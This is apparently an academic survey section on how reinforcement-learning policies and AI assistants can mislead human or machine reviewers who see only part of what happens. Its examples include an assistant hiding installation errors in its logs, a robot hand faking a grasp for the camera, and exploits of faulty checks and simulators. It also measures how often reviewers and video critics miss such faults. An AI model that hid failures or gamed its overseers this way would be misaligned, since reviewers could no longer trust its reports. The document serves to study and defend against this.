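Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a general theory of feedback from people who see only part of what happens. Let $s$ be everything that happens in a rollout, $G(s)$ its true value to the reviewer, and $O(s)$ the part that the reviewer sees. The reviewer considers which rollouts $s'$ could have produced that view, and gives each a probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$. The rollout's apparent value is the average over these possibilities:

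$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value of the rollouts from policy $\pi$, and $J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)$ the average value reviewers believe those rollouts have. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, the best policy under the learned reward is the one with the highest $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$, provided that a given rollout always produces the same view.

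This also limits how bad the winning policy can be. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, credit this limit to Lang and colleagues and express it through the evaluation error $\Delta(\pi) = J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$, which is positive when reviewers overrate a policy. If $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ looks best and $\pi^*$ is truly best, then $J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi_{\mathrm{obs}})$ is at least $J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi^*)$, which rearranges to

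$$\Delta(\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}) - \Delta(\pi^*) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{obs}})$$

A worse policy can win only if the reviewers' error favours it by at least as much as it falls short.

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, both by comparison with the truly best policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better than the best one, and reviewers overestimate its rollouts by more on average.
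- **Overjustification:** reviewers underestimate the policy's rollouts by less on average, but its true value is lower. It has given up real value to make a better impression.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if training selects a policy that looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The faked grasp is deceptive inflation. A robot that kept stopping work to hold the ball up to the camera would show overjustification. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive, because both concern only the reviewer's errors and the policy's value.

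### A worked example

Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with a software assistant that installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The reviewer sees only a log, in which the assistant can either record any error or suppress error messages so that a failed installation leaves no trace.

The driver is worth 1 point and a working CUDA installation another 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses 1 more. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the reviewer suspects a hidden failure with probability $h$ and otherwise assumes the assistant stopped after the driver.

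Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time and that $h$ is 0.5. A hidden failure is really worth $1 - 6 = -5$. The reviewer sees a log that doesn't mention CUDA and values it at $0.5 \times (-5) + 0.5 \times 1 = -2$. Hiding errors therefore has these true and apparent values:

$$J = 0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-5) = 3.0, \qquad J_{\mathrm{obs}} = 0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 4.5$$

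The table compares this with the assistant's other options and adds a case where CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the reviewer is 90% suspicious.

| Policy | True value (50% success, h = 0.5) | Apparent value | True value (10% success, h = 0.9) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the driver, then stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | **1.0** | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
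| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When success is likely, logging errors is the best policy, but hiding them looks better to the reviewer. The reviewer overrates the hiding policy by 1.5 points, which outweighs the half point by which it is actually worse. This is deceptive inflation. Logging looks better only if the reviewer's suspicion is above five-sixths.

When an attempt is unlikely to succeed, the assistant should install the driver and stop. Greater suspicion stops the assistant from hiding errors, but it also makes the reviewer treat an innocent silence as a probable cover-up. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, as long as the assistant logs the failure. This is overjustification, and it loses 3.5 points.

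In experiments with a simulated reviewer, training selected the policies that the theory predicts in both cases. The theory assumes that reviewers calculate expected values over every possible course of events, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge real people don't do. It also assumes that the reviewer doesn't know how the policy behaves. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaved would not misjudge it on average. This suggests that a reviewer who has already caught the hand faking a grasp will be harder to mislead than a newcomer.

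### Correcting for a mistaken belief

Lang and Forré suggest applying feedback to the event the reviewer thought had happened. If a person approves of the video because the ball seems to be in the hand, the system should infer that the person likes grasping, and reward real grasps.

The system then has to know what the reviewer believed. Lang and Forré acknowledge that researchers can't list all the features of a situation that a person cares about, and Li and colleagues object that belief models written by hand don't carry over to open-ended tasks. Even a correct belief model may not be enough. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the system can't learn from the reviewer's choices how much the reviewer values each outcome. When Lang and colleagues gave the learning system the correct beliefs in four test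 cases, it found the best policy in three but still hid errors in the fourth.

For a simulated hand, anyone who knew enough to model the confusion could simply add a contact check.

### Written code doesn't reward approval

Text2Reward, Eureka, ICPL and REvolve train the policy on code that computes a reward from state variables, not on predicted human approval. A person's opinion matters only between training runs. Text2Reward's cube-stacking reward calls a simulator function that checks whether the arm is holding the cube, so a hand that merely blocked the camera's view of the cube would earn no holding bonus. The calculation doesn't use the camera's position, so training doesn't reward the policy for finding a blind spot.

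A reward written as code can also penalise things that reviewers can't see. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties on large torques from their robot tasks because torques are "not directly visible to a human supervisor". The reward for Eureka's running humanoid kept its penalty on energy use through all four rounds of critique, although no comment mentioned energy.

A written comment can lead to a more accurate reward than the reviewer could give by sight alone. If a reviewer asks the robot to hold the ball, the language model can write this as a check for contact, which the policy must satisfy even in rollouts where a viewer couldn't tell a real grasp from an apparent one. In effect, this credits the comment to the event the reviewer had in mind, much as Lang and Forré propose, but without a model of the reviewer's beliefs. It works only if the simulator exposes the right quantity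 and the reviewer thinks to ask for it.

Learned approval also has an advantage, because people can choose the more graceful of two movements without having to define grace. OpenAI's researchers trained a one-legged robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a reviewer less than an hour. They also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and it produced a much less elegant flip.

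Written reward code can also depend on the camera. According to *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), reward functions on real robots often rely on rough substitutes for a state variable, such as tracking coloured pixels in part of a camera image. A hand that blocked the right pixels could mislead such code, just as it could mislead a person watching the same image.

A faked grasp could also arise in simulation by accident. Suppose a language model writes a reward for the hand being close to the ball but leaves out a check for contact. The best policy might keep the hand beside the ball, which could look like a grasp from a bad angle, and the reviewer would then miss the mistake in the critique round. This accident requires both a faulty reward and a badly placed camera, whereas in 2017 reinforcement learning favoured behaviour that exploited the camera's position.

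Researchers have since gone back to rewarding robots directly for looking successful, with software as the judge instead of a human reviewer. *CriticHack* (2026) trains robot policies on the probability of success that a video model, Robometer, assigns to the end of a run. As a countermeasure, the researchers return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and re-render the frames before scoring them, so the policy gains nothing by moving those objects into a misleading arrangement.

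### Choosing the best-looking policy

Although the reward code doesn't reward approval, people still influence which code is kept. ICPL's reviewer picks the best of six videos in each iteration, and the language model builds on that choice. The inequality Lang and colleagues established applies here too, because it requires only that the winner looked best.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each policy has a true quality and a misleading appearance, meaning anything that makes it look better or worse than it is. Both vary from policy to policy according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, they are independent, and the reviewer sees only their sum. If $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal values, then choosing the best-looking of $n$ policies gives an average gain of

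$$\frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

in true quality, and exactly the same gain in misleading appearance. For six policies, $m_6$ is about 1.27, so each gain is about 0.90. These figures are an illustration and not measurements from any experiment.

| Policies to choose from | Gain in quality if the reviewer could see it | Gain in quality when choosing by looks | Gain in misleading appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
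| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

Choosing the policy that looks best achieves about 71% of the possible gain in quality, which is far better than choosing at random. But half of the apparent improvement is false, and comparing more policies increases the real and false gains together. Repeated rounds can also increase both if the language model keeps whatever made the last winner look good and adds new variation.

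If extra cameras or depth cues halved the standard deviation of misleading appearance, choosing the best-looking of six would raise quality by 1.13 and misleading appearance by only 0.28. If misleading appearance instead varied twice as much as quality, the same choice would raise quality by 0.57 and misleading appearance by 2.27.

The model probably understates how serious all-or-nothing tricks are. Suppose one reward function in ten produced a policy that did nothing useful but looked perfect on video. A set of six policies would include at least one of these 47% of the time, and the 30 videos in a full ICPL experiment would include at least one 96% of the time. The one-in-ten rate is invented, and the true rate could be far lower for tasks where success is obvious.

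Selecting among finished policies is still a much weaker pressure toward looking good than training on approval. In the backflip experiment, the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, all of it scored by the reward predictor. An ICPL reviewer chooses among 30 finished policies in total, none of them trained on human approval. These systems also don't train the language model on the reviewers' choices. If they did, it could learn to write rewards whose results look good on video.

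Someone who suspects a faked grasp can also read the reward function's code to see whether it tests for contact, which isn't possible with a learned predictor. This helps only if someone thinks to check, and reviewers who are happy with a video have little reason to.

### No reported case with written rewards

No known study describes a reviewer who mistook a faked success for a real one when a language model had written the reward code. Dharna and colleagues include a related case from the dungeon game NetHack, in which a reward model was trained on a language model's judgements of progress. The policy had to find a character called the Oracle and appeared to succeed 40% of the time, but it had stayed on the first level and eaten a monster that causes hallucinations. Other monsters then changed their appearance at random, and when one beside the player looked like the Oracle, the game's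 success check counted the task as complete. The reward in this case was learned rather than written as code, and the error was made by an automated check rather than a human reviewer. The researchers found the exploit by examining the policy's behaviour.

The absence of reports is only weak evidence that reviewers aren't being misled, because people can report only the deceptions they discover. ICPL's volunteers worked on five tasks whose hidden scores could have exposed a policy that looked excellent but performed badly. But Eureka's score for the running humanoid could not have shown that a gait only looked safe, and ICPL's jumping task had no score.

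## Robot-arm tests: near misses, rough motion and rare faults that video can hide

The hand that faked a grasp misled people about what they were seeing. Reviewers can also miss a fault that is visible but only a few pixels wide, or one that occurs in one run out of fifty. A student project for a Stanford course measured two easily overlooked faults, near misses and rough motion, in simulated robot arms whose rewards GPT-4o had written. The project had no human reviewers, so it shows which faults such rewards can leave but not how many of them people would catch.

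### Two tasks and three measures

In the first task, FetchPickAndPlace, the arm has to grasp an object and carry it to a target. In FetchSlide, it has to push a puck so that the puck slides to a target. An attempt succeeds if the object is within 5 cm of the target. GPT-4o's first drafts were

$$r_{\text{pick}} = \begin{cases} 1 & d < 0.05 \\ -d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{slide}} = -d - 0.01\,\lVert a\rVert$$

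where $d$ is the object's distance from the target in metres and $\lVert a\rVert$ is the size of the arm's action. The two students then had GPT-4o revise each reward from training statistics, as in Eureka's automatic search.

They measured the success rate over 100 attempts and what they call reward alignment, the correlation between an attempt's total reward and whether it succeeded. A value near 1 means that successful attempts reliably receive more reward. To measure roughness, they counted how often an action exceeded a size limit and how often it changed too much from one step to the next, which they call a jerk violation. Both counts use the commands sent to the arm, not the forces it exerts.

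| Task | Training | Success | Correlation | Oversized actions | Jerk violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | First draft | 14% | 0.28 | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Slide | Refined reward | 64% | 0.87 | 11.9% | 14.3% |
| Slide | Physical penalties | 62% | 0.82 | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Pick and place | First draft | 37% | 0.88 | 34.1% | 31.8% |
| Pick and place | Refined reward | 52% | 0.96 | 15.5% | 24.4% |
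| Pick and place | Kept near a reference policy | 93% | 0.72 | 23.3% | 57.5% |
| Pick and place | Physical penalties | 3% | 0.99 | 59.2% | 0.1% |

The students had expected more reward hacking than they found. Only the first sliding reward clearly failed to match the task, and automatic refinement largely fixed it.

### Stopping at six centimetres or at four

The first sliding reward is almost the same for a near miss as for a success. A puck at rest 6 cm from the target earns −0.06 per step and one at 4 cm earns −0.04, but only the second counts as a success. If both pucks started 30 cm away, the per-step reward has risen 92% as much for the near miss as for the success. The pick-and-place reward jumps from −0.06 to 1 over the same two centimetres, a change 53 times as large as the sliding reward's.

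Stopping short is still a failure rather than an exploit, because the sliding reward is highest on the target. The penalty on actions doesn't change this. Ten extra steps of pushing with an action of size 1 reduce the total reward by 0.1, while resting two centimetres closer for 30 steps adds 0.6. However, the reward gives a policy that keeps stopping at 6 cm little incentive to improve.

Differences between attempts can easily change the score by more than that 0.6. If the target is 10 cm farther away and the puck takes ten steps to get moving, the attempt loses a full point even if nothing goes wrong. A successful slide to a distant target can therefore score lower than a near miss on a close one, which would help explain the correlation of 0.28. The success rate doesn't record how far off the failures were, so many pucks may have missed by much more than a centimetre.

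The correlation also depends on the policy, which makes it an imperfect grade for a reward. If $p$ is the success rate, $M_1$ and $M_0$ are the average rewards of successful and failed attempts, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all rewards, then

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{\sigma}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The gap between successes and failures grew from about 0.8 standard deviations with the first draft to 1.8 with the refined reward, a real improvement. But the correlation tripled partly because success became more common. The higher success rate alone would have raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.39. The correlation of 0.99 in the last row of the table is based on only three successful attempts out of 100.

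Nobody has tested whether reviewers can tell a puck 6 cm from the target from one 4 cm away. If the video is 500 pixels wide and shows 1.5 metres of table, the 2 cm difference is about seven pixels, or about three if it lies along the line of sight of a camera looking down at 30 degrees. Most people could probably see which puck was closer if the videos were side by side. With only one video, they would have no way to know where the 5 cm limit lies, and "it reaches the target" would be a fair description of either result. A ring drawn on the table 5 cm from the target would make the judgement easy.

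A reviewer who noticed the problem would need very little expertise to fix it. The comment "It keeps stopping just short" gives a language model nearly all the information it needs to add a bonus inside the limit, which GPT-4o had already done for the other task.

### An arm that succeeds more and moves worse

The best pick-and-place policy's success rate rose from 52% to 93% after the students penalised it for straying from a reference policy trained only on success and failure. Its jerk violations also rose, from 24.4% to 57.5%. Anyone selecting policies by success rate would have chosen it. Whether the added jerk is a fault depends on the load, and the students asked readers to imagine a fragile one.

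Video does show some of this. The students watched recordings of their policies and described the 93% policy as more aggressive, with larger corrective movements. But they had trained the policies and built the roughness measures themselves, so they knew what to look for.

They also seem to have missed oversized actions when they watched the videos. When they added penalties for large actions, abrupt changes and rough handling, the pick-and-place arm almost stopped succeeding. They described its motion as overly cautious and visually safe, and concluded that what they saw on video closely matched their measurements. Yet this policy issued oversized actions on 59.2% of steps, the highest figure in the table and nearly four times the rate without the penalties. It had almost no jerk violations, so it was apparently giving large commands that hardly changed, which would look calm on video if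 the arm was pushing against something that didn't move.

The large actions may be harmless. Part of each action opens or closes the gripper, and holding that command at its limit makes the whole action large without straining the arm. The project didn't measure forces, so it is unclear whether the arm was strained. Either way, the motion looked gentle on video but not in the measurements.

### Strain on the motors

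Experiments on real robots have measured the forces that the students could not. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended Eureka to rewards for real hardware. They point out that a policy can often raise its score in simulation by over-exerting the motors, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring reward will tend to favour rewards that don't penalise over-exertion. To counter this, they asked GPT-4 to write rewards for smooth, steady motion as well as speed.

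For a four-legged robot, the resulting reward multiplies terms for speed, torso height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness, so a robot that runs at the right speed but shakes loses a share of its whole reward and cannot make up the loss by running better.

The clearest evidence of strain comes from a side experiment. Policies trained under very wide variations in friction and other physical settings walked at 1.43 metres per second on the real robot, faster than the 1.32 of a policy trained with a human-designed reward, but torque readings from the hips showed that they were using excessive force. Gentler policies had the same reward, so the training conditions caused the strain, but the result still shows that a robot can walk well while overworking its joints. A reviewer could plausibly miss the strain on video, though this is untested. Some overworked gaits look unnatural, and people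 may notice those.

Video can also hide contact forces in robot-arm tests. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents used a few minutes of recorded successes and failures to write programs that judge whether a real robot has finished its task. For pushing a pin into a hole 4 mm wide, the agents settled on a check that combines the camera image with the arm's height and an estimate of force. This suggests that the image alone was not the best guide to whether the pin was in, although the researchers didn't report a comparison with human viewers.

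### Vibration

According to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), reinforcement learning tends to exploit high-frequency signals to get high rewards, which causes jittery motion and failures when a policy moves from simulation to a real robot. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) adds that such oscillation wears out components and can greatly shorten their lives.

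The best-documented case involves drones. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) describes controllers whose hand-written reward already penalised high motor acceleration. They were consistently smooth in simulation, but in real flight their motor signals oscillated rapidly, heating the motors and draining the battery. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues trained a drone's controller to act more smoothly, and its power consumption fell by almost 80%.

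A video recorded at 30 frames per second can't correctly represent vibration above 15 cycles per second. A joint that shakes 29 times per second appears to sway once per second, and one that shakes exactly 30 times per second appears to stand still. A real camera would at least blur the joint, but a simulator usually renders each frame without motion blur.

A faster camera would help less than one might expect, because fast vibration is also small. For a joint that shakes with peak acceleration $A$ at $f$ cycles per second, the distance it moves to either side is

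$$x = \frac{A}{(2\pi f)^2}$$

At 10 metres per second squared, roughly the acceleration of gravity, that distance is about 6 cm at two shakes per second. At 30 shakes per second, it is 0.28 mm, which is less than a pixel in most robot videos.

The vibration and its harmful effects are therefore well demonstrated on real drones, and simple arithmetic shows why video would hide them. But nobody has documented a reviewer approving a vibrating robot in a critique round with a language model.

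### Errors in the simulated physics

A simulated video reflects the simulator's physics, including any errors. When Ma and colleagues put a policy from the original Eureka method on the real four-legged robot, it moved at 0.0 metres per second. The search had chosen the policy's reward because it scored well on running, so the robot presumably ran in simulation, and a reviewer watching that video would have found little to criticise. A policy trained with DrEureka's reward in the same unvaried physics reached 1.21 metres per second. The main difference was DrEureka's request for safe, smooth motion, so the original reward was at least partly at fault.

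That failure is demonstrated, but it need not have been an exploit. A gait can depend on inaccurate physics without gaining any reward from the inaccuracy. An error in a quantity that the reward measures is more dangerous, and Ma and colleagues found one while training a robot hand to spin a cube. The simulator sometimes reported extreme rotation speeds, so they told GPT-4 to aim for only 0.25 radians per second. In the printed code, the reward for spinning at $\omega$ radians per second, once $\omega$ is above that target, is

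$$0.25 + \big(1 - e^{\,0.25-\omega}\big)$$

which never exceeds 1.25. A genuine spin at 1 radian per second earns 0.78, and a false reading of 100 earns 1.25. If the reward had simply equalled the speed, one false reading of 100 would have been worth as much as 100 steps of real spinning, and a policy might have learned to jolt the cube in whatever way produced such readings. The researchers prevented this, so the exploit itself remains only plausible.

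A robot can perform better in the laboratory than in simulated video, even when the simulator's physics is inaccurate. The same researchers trained the four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, which their simulator treated as rigid. The robot stayed on for an average of 15.4 seconds in the laboratory and 10.7 seconds in simulation, where they had deliberately varied the conditions more.

### How well do people spot a faulty agent?

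Besides moving badly, a policy can succeed for the wrong reason. The best-known false success on a robot is the hand that blocked the camera's view. Dharna and colleagues class this as bypassing human oversight. Xiao and colleagues guarded against a similar mistake by using two camera views to judge whether a strap had passed through the head of a zip tie.

The most useful measurements of how well people detect faults come from a video game. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) reports a study in which researchers planted a fault in an agent that played Space Invaders. The agent could not see the part of the screen that contained its own ship. Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes, then watched one full episode by this agent and one by a normal agent. Both agents cleared all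 the enemies and avoided every bullet in these episodes.

The researchers told people that one agent had a malfunction and asked them which one. In two groups of 30, 57% and 63% chose correctly. Leaving out the five people who couldn't tell, 36 of 55 were right. Guessing would produce that result only about 3% of the time, but 36 of 55 is weak for people who knew that a fault existed.

They did worse at identifying the fault. The question offered four answers: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. No one in the first group chose the right one from the video, although random guessing would have given seven or eight correct answers. The footage seems to have pointed people towards a wrong explanation. One participant in the other group thought the faulty agent couldn't see the barriers, because they had more damage on the ship's side. The damage may well have been there, but the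 cause was that the agent couldn't see its own ship. In a critique round, a comment based on this mistake would lead the language model to penalise hitting barriers.

The first group then studied generated images showing how a scene would have to change for the agent to act differently. Afterwards, 90% picked the faulty agent and 60% named its fault. The other group saw real game frames chosen for a similar purpose, and its success rate fell to 47%, so extra information can also confuse people.

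What people choose to watch may also matter. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), 13 graduate students investigated a simulated car that drove normally until it was in a certain lane and above another car on the screen, then tried to crash. They saw two videos of the fault, guessed at the trigger and checked their guesses. Eight of them could search for clips, such as those in which the car started in lane 2, while the other five had a fixed set of 40 highlights. Six of the eight revised their guess, compared with one of the five. Four of those six got closer to the answer. With so few people, a gap that large in how many revised would arise by chance about 10% of the time, but a real effect is plausible because someone who can search can look for a clip that would prove the guess wrong.

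In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), a study using a strategy game, only eight participants pointed out an error in how the agent estimated value, which made it give too much weight to unlikely dangers. All eight had seen information about the agent's rewards. The misread joints in Eureka's code, which were also invisible without the reward function, suggest that people need reward information to catch such faults in robots too.

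None of these studies used a robot or a reward written by a language model. The Space Invaders test was harder than most critique rounds in that the researchers chose videos in which the faulty agent played well, but easier in that participants, unlike real reviewers, knew in advance that something was wrong. Its results provide little evidence about faults as obvious as a robot running in a squat, but they are a reason for caution about policies that appear to succeed.

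### A fault in one run out of fifty

If a fault occurs in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent videos contains it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For a fault in 2% of runs, ten videos give a chance of 18%. Raising it to 95% takes 149 videos.

| Share of runs with the fault | Chance of appearing in 10 videos | Videos needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
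| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 2% | 18% | 149 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

Watching 149 videos of 30 seconds each takes about an hour and a quarter, for one policy in one critique round. An ICPL reviewer would have to do this for six policies at a time.

The table's figures are for a reviewer who recognises the fault every time it appears. People picked the faulty Space Invaders agent about 60% of the time. If the reviewer recognises the fault at that rate, the chance of catching a 2% fault in ten videos drops to 11%, and a 95% chance requires 249 videos. The 60% is only illustrative, because those people were choosing between two agents.

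By the same formula, ten videos without a fault are still compatible with a fault rate as high as 26% at the usual 95% level. That may not matter for a backflip in a simulator, but even one bad run in a thousand could be unacceptable for an arm working next to people. A reviewer would have to watch about 3,000 videos to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that rare, which is too many to be practical.

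The calculation applies only to faults that arise at random in the recorded conditions, not to those that occur only in heavy traffic or on an unfamiliar floor.

Choosing videos deliberately takes the reviewer much less time than watching more of them. A simulator can run a policy 1,000 times overnight, and a 2% fault would occur in about 20 of those runs. If a program sorts the runs by final distance from the target, peak torque or largest change in action, the reviewer can watch the ten most extreme. This works only if the fault affects one of the quantities used for sorting, but the reviewer doesn't have to know in advance what the fault looks like.

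### Faults that appear with more training

A video also shows the policy at only one point in its training. In the walking example at the start, a low weight on energy made scrambling on the belly earn more reward than walking. A policy that learned to walk first would look perfect on video, but with more training it might find the scramble after the reviewer had approved the reward and stopped watching. An early critique can also lead the language model to rewrite a good reward, if the clumsy policy in the video would have learned the intended behaviour without any change to the reward.

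*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reward's apparent quality depends on when it is tested. The researchers compared three candidate rewards for training a simulated arm to open a cabinet. At several points in training, they copied the partly trained policy, briefly continued training one copy with each reward, and compared the copies by success at the task.

At step 500, one reward led most often, but by margins too small to trust. It never led at steps 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000. Comparisons first became reliable at step 1,000 when the copies trained for at least 200 more updates, and at step 1,500 when they trained for only 50 or 100.

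Which reward won depended on how long the test ran, even when the result was reliable. At step 1,500, one reward won every repeat after 100 updates, but a different one won every repeat after 400. Both results met the researchers' standard for a trustworthy comparison. At step 2,000, none of the comparisons met that standard. These results complicate the paper's broader conclusion that rankings become informative once the policy is competent enough.

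Policies also lost skills they had gained. With the most faithful reward used from the start, the average success score fell from a peak of 0.215 to 0.022 at the end of training. The best schedule, which began with an easier reward and then switched, peaked at 0.389 and ended at 0.163. Peak scores somewhat overstate a policy's skill because the highest of many measurements is partly luck, but the tenfold drop in the first case is too large to dismiss. A reviewer could reach opposite conclusions about the same reward from a video of the best moment and one from the end of training.

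Wu and colleagues found that a short test can rank rewards in an order that changes with further training. A reviewer who watches early policies relies on the same kind of test. The study had no human reviewers and did not look for exploits, so it doesn't show that gaming appears late in training.

Systems that save time with short trial runs are the most likely to miss gaming that starts later in training. Wang and colleagues apply their automatic check for gaming after trial runs of 500 attempts, while the final policy trains for 3,000. Their check for policies that have stopped improving needs more than 1,000 attempts, so it is inactive in the standard trials. If no draft passes early, the procedure sends the language model's last rewrite to full training without a trial. A critique loop that ends with a rewrite also leaves that rewrite untested, so someone needs to watch the final policy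 after training.

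## Machine video critics and comparisons with a reference policy as additional checks

A reviewer can miss a fault because they overlooked it in the video or because the video didn't show it. Changing either the reviewer or what they review helps to separate these causes. Several research groups have replaced the person with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. Another group had the reviewer compare each new policy with a fixed reference policy.

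### GPT-4V and 114 staged faults

*Task Success is not Enough* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a machine critic notices when a robot reaches its goal in an undesirable way, such as handing someone scissors point first. The researchers collected 175 videos of 51 household tasks, most of them performed with a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot gripper. From these they built 114 test cases, each with a known fault and a flawless video for comparison. This comes close to the missing experiment of planting faults and counting how many a reviewer catches. But the reviewer was a machine, and people staged most of the faults, so those faults didn't come from a policy exploiting its reward.

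The January 2024 version of GPT-4V received up to 30 frames per video and listed anything undesirable. One usable criticism was "the robot gripper made contact with the plate while trying to grasp the carrot". The researchers then repeated the test with people telling GPT-4V which of the events it had described did not happen.

| Measure | GPT-4V alone | With people checking events |
|---|---|---|
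| Most important faults identified | 69% | 63% |
| Criticisms that were valid | 62% | 98% |
| Flawed videos criticised | 93% | 78% |
| Flawless videos left uncriticised | 6% | 98% |

Without help, GPT-4V criticised 94% of the flawless videos and 93% of the flawed ones, so whether it criticised a video did not indicate whether the video was flawed. A critique loop that runs until GPT-4V has no criticisms would almost never end.

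Most of the invalid criticisms described events that had not occurred. GPT-4V was much better at judging behaviour than at perceiving it in video. When the researchers gave the text model GPT-4 a written narration of each flawed video, it located and explained the fault in 110 of the 114 cases. That test was easier, because the person who wrote the narration had already picked out the events that mattered.

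Even a valid criticism did not always help. In a trial with a real robot arm, GPT-4V reported that "the robot caused pasta sauce to drip onto the counter". The language model controlling the arm then moved the spoon along a different path, but it should have let the sauce drip back into the jar first. About 31% of the valid criticisms lacked an explanation that a robot could act on.

Guan and colleagues did not test human reviewers on the same videos. People supplied the reference answers, so the results can't show whether an ordinary viewer would have caught more than 69% of the faults.

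### Newer models complain too much or too little

Machine critics still often report failures that aren't there. *RoboGaze* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 914 robot videos made by video generators. Human annotators had found no failure in 210 of them. When asked to reason step by step and report failures, the models left only 17% of these 210 videos uncriticised on average. A system that re-examines the frames for each suspected failure before reporting it raised this to 85%. Senior annotators, scored against one another on a smaller set, reached 93%.

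The re-examination leads the critic to miss few additional failures. With the open model Gemma4-31B, removing it raised the share of severe failures found only from 91% to 94%, but cut the share of clean videos left uncriticised from 86% to 21%.

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) found the opposite tendency. They asked 13 models whether robot arms had succeeded in 2,197 recorded attempts. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success". After watching a failed attempt at stacking, Gemma wrote, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." However, two detectors built specially for robots called nearly everything a failure. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

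The wording of the request probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Models asked to list failures reported some even in good videos, while models asked whether the task had succeeded tended to judge unclear attempts successful. The videos also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Wording may influence people in the same way. Text2Reward's feedback form has a space for what should improve, which invites a complaint even about a good policy.

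### Is the reviewer or the video at fault?

The models tested in FailBench did well when they could recognise a failure by seeing which object had moved, for example when the robot picked up the wrong one. They did little better than chance when success depended on contact. On one set of assembly tasks, which involve small parts and precise fits, no model scored above 0.60.

Some mistakes clearly came from the judge. In one recording, a gripper never closed. From the first camera, some grapes appeared to be between its jaws, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and still wrote that the "black grapes are now inside the gripper jaws". This resembles the case of the hand that only appeared to grasp an object, but here the video contained enough information to show that there was no grasp. *MVR* uses additional viewpoints to deal with blocked views,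 but they help only if the judge reconciles them.

Navasardyan and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash choose the part of the picture that would settle the outcome, then judge a crop of that part. Its score rose from 0.773 to 0.797, which suggests it had sometimes overlooked visible evidence. On the assembly tasks, it rose only from 0.567 to 0.591. Either the images don't show whether the parts are touching, or the model can't tell from them. A human score on the same recordings would help decide between these explanations, but the researchers tested only models.

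In the RoboGaze study, the system fell furthest short of human performance in the categories where annotators disagreed most, such as whether a movement was physically plausible. Across six categories, the correlation between the shortfall and the annotators' agreement was −0.94. The study concludes that the system is limited partly by what anyone can determine from video frames. Six categories are few, but the pattern makes sense, since a judge can't reliably match annotators who don't agree with each other.

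This benchmark counts only failures that annotators could see, so it also understates the problem of hidden faults, such as overloaded motors, which a reviewer with a perfect score could still miss.

### Machine critics inside the reward loop

*Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete critique loop without a human reviewer. The system, MoVLR, controls a simulated human body with 206 joints and 700 muscles. In each round, a planner moves the body according to the current reward, Gemini 2.0 Flash analyzes the video, and a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder, edits the reward code. A run of 15 rounds takes about two hours because the planner needs no training.

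The prompt tells Gemini to "point out specifically areas that need to be improved". Gemini must first say whether the body completed the task, yes or no, then describe the main problems and their likely causes in the movement, and finally suggest reward terms to add or reweight. Gemini also receives the existing terms and their weights, so it can connect a fault in the video to a gap in the reward, which Text2Reward's reviewer could not do without seeing the code. Qwen's instructions call for a few small edits and discourage unrelated changes.

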